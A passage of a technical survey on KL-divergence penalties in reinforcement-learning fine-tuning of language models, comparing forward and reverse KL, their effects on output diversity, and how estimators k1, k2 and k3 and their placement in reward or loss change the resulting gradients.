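Self-distillation was better on the first attempt, but further attempts added much less because they tended to repeat the first. In a second task, where models had to find paths through a graph, self-distillation found the fewest different routes, and more varied demonstrations from other models did not help. The theory covers only sampled demonstrations, so it may not apply when the extra information is something else, such as an error message from running the student's code.

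Reverse KL contributes to the narrowing. It fits the student to the geometric mean of the teacher's distributions over all demonstrations, whereas forward KL fits it to their ordinary average. In the example of the two proofs, forward KL would leave algebra at 61% after the first round instead of 70%. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* found that entropy collapsed with reverse KL on chemistry questions, but not with a slowly updated teacher and a divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL. *dOPSD* (2026), which applies self-distillation to models that generate text by diffusion rather than one token at a time, obtained better results with forward KL on every task.

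However, entropy is an imperfect measure of this kind of diversity, because a model can vary its wording a great deal and still solve a problem the same way each time. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token-level entropy than the GRPO models but solved fewer questions in sixteen attempts.

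## The direction of the penalty and the diversity of outputs

Reinforcement learning tends to make a language model's answers more alike. A common explanation is the direction of the reference penalty. On this account, reverse KL is mode-seeking, so a policy trained with it settles on one kind of answer, whereas forward KL would preserve the others. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about training with verifiable rewards.

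However, "mode-seeking" describes how a limited model fits a target with several peaks. A reference penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, which is usually the more varied of the two, so a penalty in either direction pulls the policy back towards variety. One of the paper's own results fits this view, because training for reward narrowed the model less with a reverse-KL penalty than without one. Before training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 75.0% of the problems in Bird, a database-query benchmark, at least once in sixteen attempts. GRPO with no reference penalty lowered this to 67.7%, while a run with a reverse-KL penalty ended at 71.8%.

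### The optimum under a forward-KL penalty

With the forward KL as the penalty, the quantity to maximise for one prompt is

J(π) = Σ π(y|x)·r(x, y) − β·Σ π_ref(y|x)·ln( π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x) )

Let Λ be the Lagrange multiplier for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. At the optimum, r + β·π_ref/π = Λ for every response, so

π(y|x) = β·π_ref(y|x) / ( Λ − r(x, y) )

Λ must exceed the highest reward, and exactly one such value makes the probabilities sum to 1. Λ has no simple general formula, but multiplying both sides of the equation by Λ − r and summing over responses shows that Λ equals the policy's expected reward plus β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives this optimum, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives the optimum for each direction.

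The earlier example had three responses with reference probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The table compares the optimal policy under the two directions of the penalty.

| Penalty | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 1.63 | 0.71 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.25 | 0.087 | 0.072 | 0.840 | 1.75 | 0.55 |
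| Forward KL, β = 0.377 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 1.63 | 0.72 |

At β = 0.25, the forward penalty gives the narrower policy, but the two penalties are not equally strong at the same β. The last row gives a fairer comparison by matching the expected reward, and the entropies there are almost the same. But reverse KL leaves most of the remaining probability on the second-best response, while forward KL leaves slightly more on the worst response than on the second-best, because the worst was the most common under the reference model.

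When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, even this difference disappears. Both formulas multiply the probability of every correct answer by one factor and that of every wrong answer by another, so two optima with the same accuracy on a prompt are the same distribution. If the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, a reverse penalty with β = 0.17 and a forward penalty with β = 0.0125 both lead to the same policy, which is right 99% of the time. Changing direction on a single problem is therefore equivalent to changing β. The equivalence is looser across many problems, because a shared β divides the improvement between easy and hard problems differently under the two penalties.

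The two optima differ most at the extremes. With rewards between 0 and 1, the forward optimum never reduces a response's probability below β/(1 + β) times its reference value, which is about 1% at β = 0.01. It does not similarly limit increases. If the earlier response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, then at β = 0.05 the reverse optimum almost never produces it, but the forward optimum gives it 95% of the probability. Training would not find that response by sampling, so the example describes the objective's optimum, not the likely result of training. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that forward KL guarantees variety.

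### Why both optima can be narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether the best possible policy under a KL penalty is varied in the first place. For two responses a and b, the tilted distribution gives

ln( π*(a)/π*(b) ) = ln( π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β

A small β turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with reverse KL at β = 0.001 the better one becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. Forward KL has a less extreme effect, but at the same β, responses that score at least 0.1 below the best still receive at most 1% of the total probability. A reward model rarely gives two good answers the same score, so with a small β the optimal policy under either penalty can put nearly all its probability on one answer.

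Equal rewards cause a different problem. As in the earlier example of two proofs, equally rewarded responses keep the same probability ratio they had under the reference model at any positive β. Lowering β therefore doesn't make a valid but rarely used method more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. The same is true under forward KL.

Between these cases, β determines whether the policy gives more probability to a familiar answer or a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a choice between an answer with reward 0.75 and log-probability −4.05 under the reference model, and a rarer answer with reward 1.0 and log-probability −5.95. According to the formula, the two answers are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the familiar answer was more likely at β = 0.15, and the better one was more likely at β = 0.10.

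They also prove that, except in trivial cases, maximising reward under a forward-KL penalty is not equivalent to fitting any fixed target by forward KL. Under a reverse-KL penalty, maximising reward is equivalent to fitting the tilted distribution by reverse KL. The mass-covering behaviour of forward KL in supervised fine-tuning therefore does not necessarily carry over to a forward-KL penalty against the reference model.

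### Changing the target

If the target is narrow, one remedy is to specify a wider one. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, MARA takes the responses whose reward reaches a threshold and picks the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor, z. Every response y above the threshold then receives a new reward:

r(z) + β·ln( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) )

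Rarer responses get a larger bonus, which exactly cancels the reference model's preference for more common ones. For example, if two correct proofs have reference probabilities of 0.12 and 0.08 and β is 0.1, the rarer proof gets a reward of 1.04 instead of 1, and the optimal policy produces both equally often. Responses below the threshold keep their original reward.

The researchers tested MARA on open-ended questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a learned reward model. A second reward model, not used in training, scored answers to new questions. GRPO scored 1.32, MARA with a reverse penalty 1.45, and MARA with a forward penalty 1.60. Ten answers to the same question contained an average of 4.0 distinct ideas after GRPO, 4.1 with the reverse version and 4.6 with the forward version. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward version's gain is distinguishable from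 noise. GRPO had also barely reduced this measure from its starting value of 4.0, so there was little lost diversity to restore. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found about 4% more molecules above the lower of two quality thresholds, but broader measures of structural variety did not consistently improve.

MARA also relies heavily on the reward. Its target gives every response above the reward threshold the same probability, however unnatural the text. A verifier that checks only the final answer would let responses with garbled reasoning pass the threshold, and the penalty would no longer discourage them.

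*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) changes the penalty instead, because a small β can make the policy favor the majority's answer much more often than raters do. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one of two answers and the reference model produces both equally often. The optimal policy's odds of giving the majority's answer are (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), so at β = 0.1 it gives that answer 98% of the time.

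The paper's remedy is to give the two parts of the reference penalty separate coefficients, α for the entropy bonus and β for the cross-entropy term, which favours text likely under the reference model. The objective and its optimum become

E[ r(x, y) ] + α·H(π) + β·E[ ln π_ref(y|x) ]

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp( r(x, y)/α )

where H(π) is the policy's entropy. At α = 1, the policy in the example gives the two answers in the raters' own proportions, 60:40. The exponent β/α also changes the ratio between equally rewarded answers, which no choice of β can do in the ordinary penalty. With α twice as large as β, a ratio of 100:1 becomes 10:1. The drawback is that the exponent also flattens the reference model's preference for sensible text. A string of nonsense that was 10¹² times less likely than a normal reply becomes only 10⁶ times less likely, and there are a great many strings of nonsense.

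### Training can overshoot the optimum

The 2026 conference version of the MARA paper attributes the loss of diversity to the objective, whichever algorithm optimises it. An experiment in the paper suggests that the algorithm contributes too. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model to output 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the original model preferred, but others settled on 2. The objective's optimum keeps the original ratio between the two numbers, so a run that always answers 2 must have moved away from that ratio. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

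Gradient ascent on expected reward can favor one correct answer over another even when both earn the same reward and there is no KL term. Suppose a policy has one logit for each of three responses: two correct answers, with probabilities of 6% and 4%, and a wrong one with 90%. The gradient of expected reward on a correct answer's logit is that answer's probability times the overall error rate. The more common correct answer therefore gains faster, and its lead over the other keeps growing. Following this gradient exactly, without sampling noise, until accuracy reaches 99% gives the two correct answers probabilities of 91.5% and 7.5%, so their ratio rises from 1.5:1 to 12:1.

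In principle, a reference penalty would restore the original ratio. At β = 0.001, however, an answer that has become eight times too common relative to the other loses only 0.002 in modified reward, so the correction is very slow.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe the same feedback in language models and add that a rare solution eventually stops appearing in the training batches at all. They conclude that a right-or-wrong reward does not itself favour a concentrated policy, and that the concentration comes from how training proceeds. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* puts the blame on the expected-reward objective, but it too rejects weak regularisation as a sufficient explanation.

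### The pull on a behaviour that is disappearing

Reverse KL barely pulls a policy back towards a token it has almost stopped producing, and the same can be true of a whole behaviour. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied a scoring rule intended to discourage guessing, which gives +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. To maximise this score, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% at λ = 4.5.

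Let p be the probability that the policy answers a question, v the corresponding logit, and p_ref and v_ref their values under the reference model. With only two options, the slopes given earlier for the two divergences simplify to

reverse KL: p·(1 − p)·(v − v_ref)

forward KL: p − p_ref

The table gives the size of each slope, which β then multiplies, for a reference model that answers 88% of questions.

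| Policy's probability of answering | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 0.065 | 0.87 |
| 0.01% | 0.0011 | 0.88 |

The reverse penalty is stronger at first, but it weakens as the policy stops answering. The gradient of the reward contains the same factor p·(1 − p), so it weakens too. If every question had its own logit, this would only slow training, because the balance between reward and penalty would stay the same. But a network shares parameters across questions. When answering everything loses points on average, the questions on which the model does badly can also lower the answer rate on questions it could get right.

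In an experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Che and colleagues found that within ten training steps the model stopped answering questions it could still solve. At that point, the gradients of both the reward and the penalty had fallen to zero. By their analysis, the penalty D(π_ref||π), which they call "reverse KL", would instead have kept the answer rate above a floor roughly proportional to β.

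That floor applies to bad behaviour as well as good. Suppose a reference model is rude in 30% of its replies, and a rude reply gets a reward of −1 while a polite one gets 0. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy is rude in about one in a billion replies under reverse KL, but in 1.4% of replies under forward KL. A developer who wants to eliminate a behaviour therefore has reason to prefer reverse KL.

For forward KL to preserve a behaviour that the policy has nearly stopped producing, training also needs examples of that behaviour. A batch drawn only from the policy will usually contain none. Responses from the reference model do contain them, which is probably important in the experiments that favour forward KL.

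### Experiments with mass-covering penalties

Li, Zhou and colleagues work with f-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL. An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the ratio of two probabilities:

D_f(P||Q) = Σ Q(x)·f( P(x)/Q(x) )

With P = π and Q = π_ref, the function f(u) = u·ln u gives reverse KL and f(u) = −ln u gives forward KL. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of P and Q from their equal mixture. It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2.

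The DPH-RL method first draws eight responses per prompt from the reference model. Prompts that the model solves at least six times out of eight, or seven for some models, form a "near-perfect" set. On this set, training only minimises the divergence from the reference model, using correct responses saved in advance. On all other prompts, training maximises reward with no reference penalty. With forward KL, training on the near-perfect set is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier correct responses.

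The table shows the percentage of SQL problems the Llama model solved. The single attempt always used the most probable token. All the runs trained on problems from Bird, and Spider is a second SQL benchmark.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, sixteen | Spider, one attempt | Spider, sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
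| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

Forward and reverse KL performed almost equally well on Bird. Forward KL did better on Spider, and its advantage was larger on mathematics, which the SQL training did not cover. GRPO without a penalty lowered the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem, from 60.4 to 52.4. With reverse KL the score fell further, to 48.5, while with forward KL it was 61.0.

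In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. When allowed multiple attempts, the model scored an average of 68.0 with reverse KL, 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen-Shannon divergence.

These comparisons vary more than the direction of the penalty, since DPH-RL also selects prompts, keeps only correct responses and trains on text from the reference model. Results for divergences between reverse and forward KL are better evidence that direction matters. The sixteen-attempt score on Spider rose from 80.1 to 82.5 and then 83.6 as the divergence moved closer to forward KL, and forward KL itself reached 85.7.

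The choice of prompts also has a large effect. When the researchers applied both the reward and the Jensen-Shannon term to all the data, the sixteen-attempt score on Bird reached 76.6, above the untrained model's, but single-attempt accuracy dropped to 57.4, below GRPO's. Much of DPH-RL's success on both measures probably comes from preserving the model's behavior on prompts it already handled well and letting it change on the others.

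Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame reverse KL, but they mean the policy's divergence from a target defined by the reward, not from the reference model. Their method, DMPO, samples a group of responses and builds a target in which each response's share is proportional to exp(r/α), where r is its reward and α is a temperature. DMPO computes the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token, so that long responses are not at a disadvantage, and penalises the squared difference between the two sets of shares. It adds this penalty to GRPO's usual loss.

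DMPO was tested on problems such as finding a short route through a set of cities, where valid answers are plentiful but good ones are rare. The quality of its solutions, relative to a standard solver's, averaged 43.9% on text problems and 43.1% on visual ones, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

DMPO is useful, but it is weak evidence for forward KL. Its loss is a squared error, which Li, Li and colleagues chose because the gradient of forward KL can become extremely large. When they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead, quality on the visual problems was 38.6%, hardly better than GRPO's. The main measure is the quality of solutions, not their variety, and DMPO's policies had lower entropy than GRPO's. Since the target covers only responses that the policy has just sampled, it cannot bring back a solution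 that the policy no longer produces.

One direct comparison of reference penalties favoured reverse KL. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, point out that an early token affects which tokens follow, and therefore their penalties. Their method, FRPO, subtracts the penalty for each token and all later ones from that token's advantage. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved within sixteen attempts when FRPO used the k3 estimator for each direction of KL.

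| Benchmark | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.8 | 75.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.2 | 22.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 18.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 79.2 | 70.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.6 | 53.1 |
| Minerva Math | 48.0 | 46.4 |

Reverse KL beat forward KL on five of the six benchmarks and led by 4.6 points on average, even though a score over sixteen attempts should reward variety. Yao, Wang and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. But the average lead shrank to 1.5 points when they subtracted a baseline to centre the penalty, so the result depends on how the penalty is estimated. FRPO computes the forward penalty on the policy's own responses, whereas DPH-RL uses saved responses from the reference model, so the two experiments tested different forward penalties.

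*Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (2026) reports a smaller difference in the other direction. It trains a 7-billion-parameter model to match the behaviour it shows when the prompt includes a suggested strategy. The model averaged 52.1% on four mathematics benchmarks with forward KL and 50.9% with reverse KL. This training fits the model to a target, and forward KL lets it learn the suggested strategy without giving up others it already uses.

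### Replaying varied solutions

A reference penalty can preserve only the variety that the reference model already has. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared this penalty with a method that stores new solutions found during training. They built ModeBench, a set of tasks in graph colouring, arithmetic, Python, algebra and meal planning. Each task has a program that checks an answer and identifies which solution it represents, so they could measure the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions, ignoring differences in wording.

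Reinforcement learning lowered this chance in 14 of 15 comparisons on a 3-billion-parameter model. The outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong commercial model, were also concentrated. It solved 128 graph-colouring problems on all eight attempts, but found only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average.

Their remedy is to keep one verified example of each solution the model has found and regularly train on the stored examples with equal weight, so a solution found once is trained on as much as one found a thousand times. This amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own solutions, including those it has stopped sampling.

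The researchers compared replay with reference penalties at six values of β, from 0.001 to 0.3, on a model with half a billion parameters. Larger values preserved more variety but lowered the share of problems solved within eight attempts. Averaged over three tasks, replay solved more problems than a reference penalty that preserved the same amount of variety.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In meal planning, two correct answers from the initial model already had a 91% chance of differing. With a penalty of β = 0.3, that chance was 93% and the model solved 83% of problems, compared with 56% and 80% with replay. In algebra, the same penalty limited learning so much that the model solved only 21% of problems, compared with 82% with replay, though neither method produced much variety. Replay also needs a checker that can tell one solution from another, and no such program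 exists for essays or open-ended conversations.

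## Estimating KL divergence from samples

Computing the KL divergence between two models' responses exactly would require a sum over every possible string, so training software estimates it from responses that the policy has generated. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that exact computation is hard even for some models far simpler than neural networks. The choice of estimator, and where the code applies it, can change both the strength and the direction of the penalty, so two runs with the same published formula and the same β may optimise different objectives.

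### Three estimators

For a token that the policy has sampled, let r = π_ref(y_t|h_t) / π(y_t|h_t). Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, described three estimators of D(π||π_ref):

k1 = −ln r

k2 = (ln r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

k1 is the log-ratio in the definition of KL divergence, so its average over the policy's own tokens is exactly right. Ziegler and colleagues used it in their modified reward. Its drawback is noise. k1 is negative whenever the policy gives a token less probability than the reference model does, and positive and negative values largely cancel when the two models are similar.

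k2 is never negative, but it is biased. Its average is a different f-divergence, which matches KL divergence only for small changes.

k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r under the policy is Σ π · (π_ref/π) = 1, so the added term averages zero and k3 is unbiased. It is also never negative, because ln r never exceeds r − 1. Statisticians call such a term a control variate. It reduces noise if it tends to be high when the original estimate is low.

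Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. After a small change, the policy gives A 60% and B 40%. After a large change, it gives A 99.9% and B 0.1%.

| Change | Estimator | Value on A | Value on B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | k1 | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.0201 | 0.199 |
| Small | k2 | 0.0166 | 0.0249 | 0.0199 | 0.004 |
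| Small | k3 | 0.0157 | 0.0269 | 0.0201 | 0.005 |
| Large | k1 | 0.692 | −6.21 | 0.685 | 0.218 |
| Large | k2 | 0.240 | 19.3 | 0.259 | 0.603 |
| Large | k3 | 0.193 | 493 | 0.685 | 15.6 |

For the small change, k1's standard deviation is ten times the true divergence and k3's is about a quarter of it. k2 is only 1% too low on average. Schulman found a similar pattern with two normal distributions whose true divergence was 0.005 nats, where the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. At a divergence of 0.5 nats, k2 was off by 25% on average, while k3 had no bias and a slightly smaller standard deviation than k2.

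The large change reverses the ranking of k1 and k3. k3 is 0.19 for 99.9% of tokens and 493 for the rest, which are all B, so its standard deviation is 71 times that of k1. A sample of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no B, and the k3 estimate is then 0.19, less than a third of the true divergence.

Amini and colleagues saw this happen with GPT-2, which they had trained by DPO to write positive film reviews. With one response for each of 512 prompts, k1 gave an average divergence of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The k3 estimate was unreliable because of negative reviews, which the original model had often written and the tuned model almost never did. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability, though samples that miss the rarest reviews would also lower it. They also applied k3 to the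 ratio for a whole response, which can be far more extreme than the ratio for one token. GRPO applies k3 to each token separately, so its estimates should usually be less noisy.

Their own estimator reduces the noise differently. At each position in a sampled response, it computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, given the history. This averages out the random choice of each token and leaves only the randomness in the histories. This Rao-Blackwellized estimator is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than k1. On the film reviews its standard deviation was 0.11, about what k1 would give with twice as many responses. Both models calculate full next-token distributions anyway, so the main extra requirement is the memory to store them.

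The lower noise also helped in training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 GPT-2 models with each estimator's gradient, with β from 0.01 to 0.1, and looked for models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence. Of these, 76% were trained with the new estimator, as were 95% of those with a divergence below 5 nats.

### Why an unbiased estimate can have a biased gradient

To reduce a divergence, training needs its gradient. Write the divergence as Σ π(y)·k(y), where k is an unbiased estimator such as k1 or k3. Both π(y) and k(y) depend on the model's parameters, so the product rule gives two parts:

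∇D(π||π_ref) = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k·∇ln π ], with y drawn from π.

The first part describes how the estimate changes on a fixed sample. The second accounts for how an update also changes which samples the policy produces.

Most code includes only one of the gradient's two parts. If a developer adds k to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed and returns only the first part. If the developer subtracts k from the reward, k is a constant that multiplies ∇ln π, and training follows only the second part.

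With k1, the first part is zero on average. The gradient of −ln r is ∇ln π, and its average is Σ π·∇ln π = ∇ Σ π = 0, since probabilities sum to 1. Putting k1 in the loss therefore gives none of the gradient on average, while putting it in the reward gives the whole gradient.

With k3, the gradient on a sampled token is (1 − r)·∇ln π. The 1 averages out as before, and what remains is

E[ ∇k3 ] = −Σ π_ref·∇ln π = ∇D(π_ref||π).

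The first part is the gradient of forward KL. The two parts sum to the gradient of reverse KL, so the second part, which comes from putting k3 in the reward, is ∇D(π||π_ref) − ∇D(π_ref||π). This term penalises reverse KL but rewards forward KL.

The table gives the average push on the logit of token B in the two-token example at β = 1. A positive push moves B's probability back towards its reference value of 50%.

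| Estimator and placement | Small change (B at 40%) | Large change (B at 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.097 | 0.007 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.097 | 0.007 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.097 | 0.007 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.499 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.003 | −0.492 |

k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient even though its value is biased, because the gradient of (ln r)²/2 is −ln r·∇ln π. k3 in the reward pushes B further down. The cause is that k3 is never negative. When the policy happens to produce a token it has nearly dropped, k1 gives it a bonus of 6.2, while k3 imposes a charge of 493.

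GRPO puts k3 in the loss. Its published formula contains D(π||π_ref), but its code follows the gradient of forward KL at each token, averaged over text that the policy wrote. A paper that reports GRPO with a "reverse KL" penalty may therefore have tested something close to forward KL, and readers can only find out by checking the code. In the training library verl, one setting determines whether the penalty goes into the reward.

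Tang and Munos derived these results in 2025 and found the mistaken gradients, which they regard as a bug, in several open-source projects. They point out that when k3 is used in the loss, it restrains the policy only through the term r − 1, which Schulman had added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by λ leaves the estimate unbiased but also multiplies the strength of the penalty in the loss by λ, so setting λ = 0 removes the penalty.

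In an experiment with 100 possible outcomes, larger samples brought the policy trained with the correct gradient closer to the tilted distribution. With k3 in the loss, the policy instead approached the optimum of the forward-KL penalty.

The difference was harder to see in a language model that stayed close to its reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems at β = 0.001. k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward at any given divergence, consistent with the small-change column. k1 in the loss required more divergence for the same reward at every β. In a second experiment, they distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into the smaller one, which began far from its target. The correct gradient steadily lowered the reverse KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

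### Later tokens and stale samples

A loss computed token by token also doesn't account for how each token affects divergence later in the reply. Suppose a policy begins half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Well", as the reference model does, but then diverges from the reference by 2 nats after "Sure" and not at all after "Well". The policy could lower its divergence by saying "Sure" less often. A token-level loss doesn't train it to do so, because there is no divergence at the first token. A penalty in the reward does, provided that each token's penalty includes those of the tokens after it, as in FRPO. In the distillation experiment, gradients that included later tokens reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level gradient.

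The derivations so far also assume samples from the current policy π, but training often uses samples from an older policy μ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO corrects for this in its reward term, using the ratio w = π/μ, but not in its KL term. They correct the KL term by multiplying k3 by w.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large open model, adopts the same correction. It repairs more than the mismatch between policies. The weight w depends on the parameters too, so differentiating the product brings back the missing second part:

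∇(w·k3) = w·(k3 + 1 − r)·∇ln π = −w·ln r·∇ln π

For each token, this is the gradient of k1 in the reward. It remains correct when π and μ are identical. In that case w equals 1 but its gradient is not zero, so removing w from the code because it equals 1 would bring the old error back.

The correction also reduces the weight on the rarest samples. For a sampled B after the large change, the factor that multiplies ∇ln π falls from 499 to 6.2. DeepSeek's researchers give this as their main reason for the correction. They say the original k3 puts very large weights on tokens that have become much less likely than under the reference model, and that the resulting noise builds up and destabilises training. They don't report a run that isolates the benefit.

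Zhang and colleagues tested their KL correction together with other changes. On AIME 2025, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 33.5% with GRPO and 50.7% with one of their corrected reverse-KL methods. That method also used different clipping, selected prompts by difficulty and periodically updated its reference model. DAPO, which includes some of these changes, scored 44.7%, so the KL correction can account for only part of the gain.

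Like the ratio in the trust-region surrogate, w corrects for the choice of one token but not for the tokens before it, so some bias remains.

### The four placements in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They began with a small model of binary sequences, for which they could calculate the exact gradient. k1 in the reward had little bias there, and k3 in the reward had the most.

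They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For each problem, they sampled five responses of up to 1,024 tokens, always from the current policy, and the algorithm compared each response's reward with the average of the other four.

| Placement | What the average gradient follows | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
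| k1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen's was unstable at β = 1, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it was stable at 0.1. When training was stable, the results resembled those of a run without a penalty, as the theory predicts. The instability probably comes from noise. On fresh samples, putting k1 in the loss is equivalent to subtracting β from the advantage of every token. The effect of this subtraction averages out over many samples, but at β = 1 the amount subtracted is as large as the whole reward for a correct answer.

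Shah and colleagues suggest that training with k3 in the reward collapsed because of the estimator's high bias and variance. The sign of the bias is a more specific explanation. Once a token becomes less likely than under the reference model, the penalty makes it less likely still, which increases the penalty the next time the token appears.

Of the two stable placements, k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than k3 in the loss. After 250 steps at β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6.21% higher on two sets of mathematics problems and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. These are relative gains, so a 19% gain would turn a score of 40% into about 48%. Llama's gain was larger in mathematics (15.94%) than in the sciences (3.65%).

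A more direct test also supports the theory. It put an estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient. With Qwen at β = 0.1, training collapsed with k3 in the reward alone but went well with k3 in both places. Using k3 in both gave the best science scores, while k1 in the reward gave the best mathematics scores. Every configuration with an unbiased gradient beat k3 in the loss alone.

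However, these comparisons use the same β for each method, which does not make the penalties equally strong. In the two-token example, k3 in the loss pushes up a token whose probability has fallen close to zero about 70 times as hard. Accuracy fell as β rose under both stable placements, so k3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it kept the policy closer to the reference model. The forward KL from the reference model also stayed lower during training with k3 in the loss, which fits this explanation. Tang and Munos compared the two gradients at equal divergence and found little difference in training reward, though they did not test other subjects. In a separate experiment, Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs or outputs of programs, and the run with no penalty did best.

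A penalty was more useful when the samples were stale. Shah and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, with β = 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. A higher level lets the sampling policy lag further behind. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward, or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, and k1 in the reward again gave the better scores on every evaluation.

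None of the four placements has an unbiased gradient on stale samples, so correctness alone cannot explain these results. k1 in the loss becomes harmful because its average gradient over μ's tokens changes from zero to −∇D(μ||π), so minimising the loss drives the policy away from the one that generated its data.

The advice to put k1 in the reward also depends on the rest of the algorithm. In the FRPO experiments, Yao and colleagues subtracted the KL penalty from the reward before GRPO's normalisation, and training collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they tried (1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters). GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, whereas the algorithms in *A Comedy of Estimators* do not. If all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only in the KL penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales those differences to have a standard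 deviation of 1, however small β is. Yao and colleagues avoid this by applying the penalty after normalisation.

*A Comedy of Estimators* leaves out k2. For models that generate text by diffusion, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) favours k2 over k1 and k3 after a test on Sudoku, because k3's exponential becomes unstable when the ratio covers a whole response. The comparison of the four placements also includes only models of up to 8 billion parameters and rewards from answer checkers. Amini and colleagues trained against a learned classifier, but only with GPT-2. Learned rewards should be tested on larger models, because a policy can often keep raising such a reward by moving further from the reference model, and the estimators disagree most at large divergences.

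## KL budgets and reward overoptimization

A policy can usefully move away from the reference model only as far as its reward stays accurate. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on summarization by training policies against an early version of their reward model at a range of values of β. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Policies that moved a little from the reference model wrote better summaries. As policies moved further, labelers preferred their summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually policies with higher predicted scores wrote worse summaries.

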